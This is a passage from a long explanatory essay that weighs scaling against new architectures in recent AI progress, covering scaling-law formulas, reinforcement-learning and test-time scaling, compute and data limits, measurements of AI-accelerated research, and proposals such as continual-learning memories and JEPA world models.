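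The success rate also leaves reliability unmeasured, because it counts how often the model made progress but not how often it presented a wrong proof as a right one on the other 3,600 or so problems. The second number matters more to someone who relies on a model where no checker exists.

Explaining a proof is also a separate skill from finding it, since a proof can be correct in every line and still tell a reader very little about why it works. Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and its citations were often irrelevant.

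The results aren't evidence that the models have coherent maps of streets or understand how balls collide. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says the kind of intelligence these proofs require may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. The experiments on maps and video suggest that a model's competence depends on how varied its training was, and in mathematics, companies can generate endless practice material and check the answers automatically. This makes it plausible that models are better at mathematics than at other tasks, though it doesn't prove that the gap is permanent.

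The proofs also don't show what kind of architecture produced them. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the systems only as internal models and have not published their designs. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company began training its model on August 28 and that by September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. These results would strongly support the broad scaling view if the model is a transformer with a long chain of thought, but if it contains a new component, supporters of the new-component view could cite the same results as evidence.

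## How much of recent progress came from scale?

The designs behind the autumn proofs are secret, so the best evidence of how much larger budgets and new ideas each contribute to progress comes from experiments that vary the two separately. The oldest of these experiments produced scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data or computing power.

A language model's loss is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.94 means this probability is typically about 14%.

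### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth power law as parameters, training tokens or computing power grows, provided the other two are not in short supply. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%. They recommended using most of any extra computing power to train a larger model. With ten times the computing power, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text.

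Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. A/N^a is the penalty for a finite model and B/D^b the penalty for finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

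DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the penalties fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81. This halves the part of the loss that scale can remove, but it requires a hundred times as much computing power, because training takes roughly 6 · N · D operations.

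Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They also noticed that the original error bars were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The two sets of constants give these losses:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
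|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The top row is Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used nearly as much computing power as Chinchilla and did worse. Both fits imply that Gopher was too large for its data, but their predictions for future models differ. The 2022 constants give the largest model a predicted loss of 1.81, slightly below the minimum possible for any model under the 2024 constants.

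Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had drawn their advice from small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions two further causes that later researchers identified. The 2020 study left the token lookup table's parameters out of its count, and it used the same warm-up period at the start of training for models of every size.

### Why loss is a poor guide to abilities

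Lowering the loss from 1.94 to 1.81 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 14% to 16%. This change doesn't show what the larger model can do that the smaller one can't.

Loss is an average over all tokens, but only a few of them determine whether an answer is right. In a worked solution of 300 tokens, three digits may matter more than all the rest, and a model could become much better at predicting those three while its average loss hardly changed. Many tests give credit only for a finished answer. If a task requires 50 correct steps, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 0.5% to about 60%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly improve gradually when researchers give credit for partial success.

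The formula also describes only how well a model predicts text like its training data. The transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately had a low loss, but it implied a nonsensical law of gravity. Further training can change how a model uses its knowledge without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

### Scaling reinforcement learning

Much of the extra computing power since 2024 has gone into further training after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early example from January 2025, reinforcement learning alone raised the share of 2024 AIME problems solved per attempt from the base model's 15.6% to 71.0%. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the move from conventional models to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models also cost more per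 answer.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how such gains grow in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Their curve is S-shaped:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves after training with compute C, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, training with nine times C_mid brings 90% of the possible gain, and a further elevenfold increase in compute brings only another 9%.

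A curve fitted to the earlier part of a single run of 100,000 processor-hours predicted the later part. Some choices in the training recipe changed the model's performance ceiling, while many others changed only how quickly the model approached it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the ceiling was about 61% on the researchers' mathematics problems. A larger mixture-of-experts model passed that ceiling with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The flattening therefore applies to one model and one set of problems, and developers can postpone it by starting from a stronger base model. These results give some support for scaling several things together, such as model size and reinforcement-learning compute.

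Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute to improve a model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the slopes of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. He estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Early increases were feasible because reinforcement learning had used a tiny share of training compute. Once it uses as much as pretraining, further tenfold increases require a substantial increase in total training compute.

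### Scaling the time spent answering

Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers. How much it helps depends partly on whether the steps of a problem can run in parallel, and heavily on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model repeated attempts at real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them on the first attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. In tasks without an automatic test, the usual ways of picking the best answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though the model kept producing correct ones.

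Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that a small model given extra computing power to answer could beat a model 14 times its size on problems the small model already solved occasionally. On the hardest problems, the same computing power was more effective when used for pretraining.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. These tasks target known weaknesses, so the results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does.

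Token counts are of little use for comparing different models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on an index of general ability. Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. The comparison doesn't show whether Astra matched Argon with fewer than half the tokens because of a larger network, better training or a different design.

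### Scaling the number of agents

Developers can also let several copies of a model work together. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one Claude model directs several others. It did 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal test of research questions, but such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate web-search benchmark, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. So much of the benefit may come from using more tokens, with the team mainly serving as a way to use them in parallel.

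In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams given matched budgets. Across 180 configurations, whether teams did better depended on the task. A team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent at financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions at once. At planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, because the losses from coordination then outweighed the gains.

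Those experiments used 2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better. But the theory of serial depth predicts the difference between the two tasks, and adding more agents can't remove it.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers compare ideas with scale by expressing each idea as a compute multiplier. A new method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computing power has a multiplier of ten. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used hundreds of published results to estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a little over four factors of ten. Computing power grew by about seven factors of ten. On a logarithmic scale, computing power therefore contributed more than 60% of the combined growth, and algorithms contributed the rest.

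They credited the transformer with a factor of about 7, which is 20% of the algorithmic gain and equal to nearly two years of progress. That seems low for the architecture the whole field now depends on. One reason they suggest is that the transformer may have made it easier to use more computing power productively.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017, on the same data. They also replaced components of modern transformers with older ones, first one at a time and then together. Most of the later improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. All the changes since the LSTM, including the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate effects.

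This was at a very small scale. At a lower loss, which takes more computing power to reach, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM had already grown from 7.9 to 29. The reason is that the two curves have different slopes. Leaving out the floor E, suppose the loss of an LSTM falls like C^(−p) and that of a transformer like C^(−q), where C is the computing power and q is larger than p. The transformer's multiplier at an LSTM budget of C then grows like

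C^(1 − p/q)

Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer. Together with the two multipliers, this implies that the transformer needed about 27 times as much compute to reach the lower loss as to reach the higher one, while the LSTM needed about 100 times as much. At that rate, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

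Extended to the budgets of 2023, the curves give these factors:

| Change | Compute multiplier in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to an early transformer | 352 |
| From Kaplan's balance of size and data to Hoffmann's | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Two changes whose value grows with scale account for 88% of the decade's algorithmic progress, measured logarithmically. Both would have helped a laboratory with a small budget much less. In a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress of the decade may have raised efficiency by only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware.

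The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budgets could train models hundreds of times that size. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the factor of 352 considerably, and far fewer people have tuned large LSTMs than large transformers. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues found. Better data could explain some of this gap, but the 22,000 may also be an overestimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite another analysis which suggests that it is about ten times too high.

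If they are right about the slopes, there is no single correct way to split the credit. The transformer is an idea, but its 352-fold gain appears only with a large enough compute budget. The measured pace of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer with the same budget.

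An idea that helps only at large scale can look mediocre in a small-scale test, so researchers may unknowingly discard an advance as important as the transformer.

### Changes inside the architecture

In a mixture-of-experts model such as DiffusionGemma, each token uses only a few of a layer's feed-forward parts, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold benefit from this design, based on earlier studies. Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found a larger benefit that increased with the training budget. Their model used 0.85 billion parameters per token and matched an ordinary model with 6.1 billion, using less than a seventh of the compute.

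Linear attention changes the part of the network that moves information between positions. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. In its simplest form, a linear layer keeps a running summary in a matrix S and updates it at each token t:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, with output S_t q_t

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value as before. The matrix never grows, so the work only doubles when the text doubles. But a fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long text, so most designers keep some layers of ordinary attention. Nemotron 3 Nano, the hybrid that NVIDIA turned into a diffusion model, similarly combines attention with state-space layers.

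*Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. This design cut the memory needed for stored keys and values by up to 75% and made training about 1.16 times as efficient. That same month, another Chinese company, MiniMax, returned to full attention for its M2 model after using a hybrid in an earlier one, because larger tests had revealed weaknesses in reasoning over several connected facts that smaller tests had missed. An architecture can evidently look better at small scale and worse at large scale, or the reverse.

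Whether such changes count as scaling depends on whether they improve the curve by a constant factor or make it steeper. A constant factor of two is worth the same as twice as many chips, so a supporter of the strict scaling view can accept it without conceding much. The value of a steeper slope grows with every increase in the budget and soon exceeds what anyone could pay for in chips. The transformer made the slope steeper, at least in 2017. Mixture of experts might too, if Tian and colleagues are right that its advantage grows. The main gain from linear hybrids so far is that long texts are cheaper to process.

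Scaling the LSTMs of 2016 might in principle have been enough to reach the loss of a 2023 model, but it would have taken hundreds of times the computing power. The LSTM comparison therefore suggests that a component can be necessary in practice even if more scale could theoretically make up for its absence.

### The Bitter Lesson

People who expect scaling to be enough often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge into programs. This helped for a while but then held progress back, and methods based on search and learning overtook these programs as computers became cheaper.

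The essay is about which kind of idea wins, and it doesn't claim that ideas are unnecessary or that any particular architecture will keep improving with more chips. An LSTM is also a general method that learns from data, but it fell behind. The transformer fits the lesson well because it has fewer built-in assumptions about the order of language and uses parallel hardware better. A future learning method that replaced it could fit just as well.

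Sutton himself does not regard large language models as a clear case of his lesson. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he objected that they learn from what people have written rather than from the consequences of their own actions. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly answers this objection because the model learns from its own attempts, but people still choose the tasks and design the checks.

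### What Google DeepMind reported in 2026

If AI systems now do much of the research, they could speed up the discovery of new ideas without more people. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to increases in computing power and organisational investment.

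AI nevertheless produced over 75% of the lab's production code, according to the report covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The report also found that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Evidently, either writing code was not the slowest part of the work, or the work left to people took up the time that AI had saved.

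Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view in a *Financial Times* interview published on November 29. The newspaper reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that the newspaper was paraphrasing Kavukcuoglu, and that the interview gives no figure for how much self-improvement contributed.

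The two accounts can both be true. Four variants of one family in five weeks show a faster schedule, but not necessarily a faster rise in ability. The index could also stay steady despite a contribution from AI, if each further gain were getting harder to find and AI help made up the difference. The only measured example Faisal cites is modest. In 2025 Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up one important part of Gemini's software by 23%, which shortened training by about 1%. The report is better evidence than the interview for what caused Argon's score, because it compares the model with a trend and names a cause.

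Anthropic's figures suggest that progress has accelerated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, placed staff inside the company from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With all developers' models included, the factor was 1.4. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up.

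Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, got a more cautious answer from a new test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot yet, though AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it.

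AI research also makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and ideas. When a company runs thousands of agents to look for a better training method, it is using test-time compute to find an idea.

### Data, power, chips and money

Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that by the end of the decade there would be enough electricity for a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, around 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. It estimated that there would be enough chips for a run about four times that size.

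Text could run short sooner. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated training passes, and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model with 15 trillion parameters and a training run of about 3 × 10^28 operations, well below the limit set by power. However, diffusion models learn more from repeated text than autoregressive models do, and reinforcement learning generates its own training data where a program can check the answers. Data are therefore a more serious limit for subjects that have little text and no automatic way to check answers.

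The newest estimates for chips suggest that growth is slowing. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total world capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity must eventually slow to the same rate.

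The compute used to train notable models has grown faster than either, by 4.1 times a year according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. It can grow faster than the world's computing capacity only by taking a larger share of that capacity each year. If the largest run used 5% of all capacity now, and training compute grew by 4.1 times a year while capacity grew by 2.5, the largest run would need all the capacity after six years. If training compute slowed to 2.5 times a year, the hundredfold increase that takes Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.81 would take five years instead of a little over three. Gundlach and colleagues add that algorithmic progress could slow as well, because the most valuable past improvements only helped when models were trained with more compute.

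Training also competes with customers for chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Longer chains of thought and teams of agents add to this demand. Hardware designed to run models eases the shortage somewhat. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

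By 2030 the scarcest input may be electricity rather than chips. The consultancy Gartner expects this, according to *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026), and Epoch AI ranked the limits in the same order in 2024.

Money looks like a less urgent constraint for now. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's construction plans that financing is unlikely to be the next thing to stop computing power from growing at the leading labs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Such spending depends on investors' patience, and in October worries about it took about half a trillion dollars off Alphabet's market value in one day.

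## Which human abilities might need a new component?

More computing power helps only if present systems can turn it into the abilities they lack. Some leading researchers doubt that they can, and have founded companies to build something else. Three of these companies, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and World Labs, have each raised a billion dollars or more, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on a news site about AI. These are the best-known critics with projects of their own:

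| Researcher | Organisation | Missing ability | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs | Predicting what actions will do | World models that predict in an abstract space |
| David Silver | Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from one's own experience | Reinforcement learning without human data |
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | Generalising from limited practice | Undisclosed |
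| Jerry Tworek | Core Automation | Learning after deployment | An architecture that keeps learning |
| François Chollet | Ndea | Adapting to wholly new tasks | Neural networks that guide a search for programs |
| Yuan Cao | Unreasonable Labs | Forming new concepts | Language models joined to symbolic reasoning |
| Ben Goertzel | SingularityNET | Abstraction and creativity | Hyperon, a mix of logic, evolutionary search and neural networks |

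If a model fails at a task but the same weights succeed once the software around them changes, the obstacle was in deployment. If the same kind of network succeeds after being trained differently, the obstacle was in training. The failure points to architecture only if a different kind of network succeeds with comparable data and computing power.

### Learning continually

Tworek worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and in 2024 he thought it might bring AGI the following year. He changed his mind because test scores rose faster than usefulness outside the laboratory. As he explains in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), researchers design training tasks for the abilities they want, then test the model on similar tasks. Users bring vaguer problems in combinations that nobody anticipated. When the model fails, it does not learn from the failure on its own, so people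 collect examples and train a new version.

A deployed model can still learn in two ways, and Tworek finds both inadequate. It can use information in its context, but the context is limited, and the model loses what it learned there when the software condenses the text or the user starts a new session. Developers can also keep fine-tuning the weights, but this takes a lot of data and can damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

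The plainest measurement of long-term memory storage comes from the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. ARC-AGI-3 gives newer evidence over shorter periods, because a player has to carry lessons from one level of a game to the next. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the earlier reasoning and summarised old context instead of cutting it off. The newest models also score higher when their reasoning is preserved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with only its own notes and 100% with its reasoning preserved, while Gemini 4 Argon goes from 49.8% to 97.5%. The weights are the same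 in both set-ups, so much of this forgetting came from how the models were deployed.

Files can also serve as memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that try a few actions at a time to test a guess about a game's rules. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain when the context fills up. The system reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours and without training any weights on the test games. It runs on an open model with 176 billion parameters, so this result, unlike Astra's, can't be due to a secret component.

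But a game lasts minutes or hours, while a job lasts years. Notes work well for rules and facts but less well for skills that people can't put into words, such as judging which customer is about to leave. And as notes accumulate, they are useful only if the model finds the relevant ones.

### A memory that learns while it reads

Some designs change a small set of weights during use. The linear-attention layers mentioned earlier keep a matrix S and add v kᵀ for each token, so that multiplying S by the key k gives back the value v. This goes wrong when a fact changes. Suppose a text puts an office on floor 3 and later moves it to floor 5, and the key has length 1. The memory then returns 3 + 5 = 8. The delta rule fixes this by adding only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns:

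S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

With β = 1, the answer is 3 + (5 − 3) = 5. The update is one gradient descent step on the squared error ‖S k − v‖², so the layer trains a small model as it processes its input. Moonshot's Kimi Linear uses a refined version of this rule.

In *Titans* (2025), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google replaced the matrix with a small neural network M, whose weights change as follows:

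u_t = η_t u_(t−1) − θ_t ∇‖M_(t−1)(k_t) − v_t‖²

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_(t−1) + u_t

The gradient is large when the memory predicts a value badly, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The term u carries some of that surprise over to later tokens, and α sets how quickly old content fades. The model computes η, θ and α from the text, and it learns to choose them well during ordinary training. It therefore learns in advance how to learn later, which is close to what Tworek proposes. The method scaled to texts of more than two million tokens and found facts hidden in long texts more accurately than the competing designs. However, the largest model had under a billion parameters, and finding a fact in a text is much easier than getting better at a job.

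The delta rule also shows why forgetting is hard to avoid. Suppose the same memory stores the laboratory's floor as 2, under a key whose product with the office's key is 0.5. Raising the office's stored floor by 2 also raises the laboratory's by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the memory now gives floor 3 for the laboratory. Facts whose keys don't overlap don't interfere with each other, but a memory of fixed size can hold only a limited number of them. Large networks have a similar problem because many abilities share the same weights.

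Of the five abilities, the case for a new component is strongest for continual learning. Better deployment has fixed most of the forgetting within a task, but nobody has shown a comparable fix for forgetting over months of experience. Still, companies freeze weights partly by choice, because weights that kept learning would differ from one customer to the next, and a model that passed its safety tests in January might not pass them in March.

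Sutton objects that language models learn from human writing. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, his 2025 essay with Silver, proposes a different remedy, in which agents learn by reinforcement over one long stream of experience. Tworek thinks reinforcement learning covers only part of what people do. A child learning to kick a ball tries, watches where it goes and adjusts. But a student learning mathematics may read a definition, compare it with others and think until it makes sense, without a reward or thousands of repetitions.

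### Learning from few examples

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview that models generalise far worse than people, which he considers their most basic flaw. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. Transformer quotes his conclusion that the age of scaling is over and "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

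The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on little text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The language model Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a child also sees and touches things, and because Chinchilla learned about far more subjects than any child.

Small puzzles allow a cleaner test, since researchers can control everything the network has seen. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles from the first ARC-AGI benchmark, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair becomes a sequence of tokens, and the network learns to predict it one token at a time. It also trains on the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not on the answers to the test questions.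 The program adds a separate learned vector to each puzzle's tokens, so the shared weights can learn what the puzzles have in common while the vector records what is specific to each. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

The 44% matches the scores of HRM and TRM, two recent designs that reuse layers in loops, so the special architectures weren't necessary, at least at this scale. But the network scored only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and Vakde points out that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A later model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, according to Faisal.

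Large models learn inefficiently during training, but they can learn very efficiently afterwards. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on games it had never seen. So existing components can learn quickly from a few examples, but only after a vast amount of training. The training method is therefore more likely to be the obstacle than the components, and it's a serious one in fields that lack vast amounts of data.

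The former DeepMind researcher Adam Marblestone questions whether people are better learners than AI models in general. He told the publication Transformer that people may just be better at learning what matters in the human world. Evolution prepared people to recognise faces, for example, but not to predict how a protein folds.

### The learner driver and the robotaxi

The news site also makes a popular comparison between human drivers and robotaxis. Its writer got a Florida driving licence after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the fleet seems to need over 130,000 times as much practice.

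The two numbers measure different things, though. The 50 hours are what a learner needs before driving alone. Waymo's cars drove most of the 200 million miles carrying passengers, after they could already drive, so the total is a poor measure of how much practice they needed. A company also needs enormous mileage to prove that its cars are safe. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so cars as safe as an average driver would have only two or three deaths in 200 million miles. The writer's 14 years without an accident cover far too few miles to prove that the writer is a safe driver.

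The learner also starts with a great deal of knowledge. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours, watching things move, judging distances, guessing what other people will do and sitting in cars. Evolution supplied the eyes and much of the brain's wiring. Waymo's software starts with detailed maps, laser sensors and whatever its engineers built in, but it doesn't have those years of everyday experience.

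The comparison shows that a well-prepared learner can add a skill faster than driving systems built from scratch have. It doesn't show how much of that advantage comes from preparation and how much from a better way of learning. A fairer experiment would measure how many extra hours a system with broad visual training needs to learn a new skill. Meta has done something like this with a robot arm.

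### Predicting what actions will do

Shortly before LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, he said that larger language models alone would not reach human-level AI, according to Transformer. He wants machines to have a world model, which predicts how an action would change the world, so that they can compare plans before carrying one out. Supporters of this idea suspect that language models fail at long tasks because they have a poor grasp of cause and effect.

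Diffusion models have turned balls into squares, which supports his view as far as physics is concerned. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes a similar criticism of interactive video generators, including its own. They produce "what a viewer would see, not what is", so a city can look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone drives through it.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a video shows a hand pushing a cup across a table while leaves move outside the window. An autoregressive model that represents the video as tokens has to assign probabilities to every next token, leaves included. A diffusion model has to denoise all the pixels, again including the leaves. Neither can know where each leaf will be, and both spend effort on it. JEPA has two encoders, which turn parts of the video into vectors,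 and a predictor that works only with the vectors:

loss = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖

Here x is the visible part of the video and y the hidden part, E and Ē are the encoders, P is the predictor, and m specifies which part is hidden. The model never has to reproduce y itself. If the leaves are unpredictable, the encoders can leave them out of the vectors and keep the position of the cup.

With this freedom, both encoders could give the same vector for every video, which would make every prediction right without the model learning anything. Meta's version avoids this by setting Ē's weights to a slowly moving average of E's weights instead of training Ē directly, which makes it hard for both encoders to end up with the same constant output.

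Meta used transformers for both the encoders and the predictor in JEPA, although the name suggests a rival to the transformer. JEPA changes what the network learns to predict.

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the first stage used more than a million hours of internet video, and the second used fewer than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. In the second stage, a new predictor learned to forecast the next vector from the current one and the arm's movement. To carry out a task, the program encodes a photograph of the goal. It then uses the predictor to test many movements, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and tries variations of them. It performs the first step of the best plan, then plans again.

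*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports these success rates with arms in two laboratories where the model had never trained:

| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding it | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and put it elsewhere | 80% | 65% |

The arm also reached an empty target position every time. These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, which is about as long as the learner driver's practice. But the model had first trained on about eleven times as many hours of video as a teenager has been awake, and the tasks are far simpler than driving. For picking up and placing objects, people also gave the model photographs of the intermediate stages, so it didn't have to break the task down itself.

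The researchers also ran the planner with Cosmos, a diffusion video model from NVIDIA. With Cosmos, the planner took about four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, and the robot never completed the pick-and-place tasks. This supports LeCun's claim that predicting every detail is wasteful when a robot has to plan. But Cosmos had been trained on different data, and because it was slower, the planner could try fewer movements, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

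On this evidence, the obstacle is what the network is trained to predict and what data it is trained on. Builders of world models also need scale. Oliver Cameron, head of the company Odyssey, describes today's general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", and companies now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras on their foreheads. If world models end up as larger transformers trained on more video with a different objective, supporters of the broad scaling view could claim them as a success.

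### Coping with wholly new tasks

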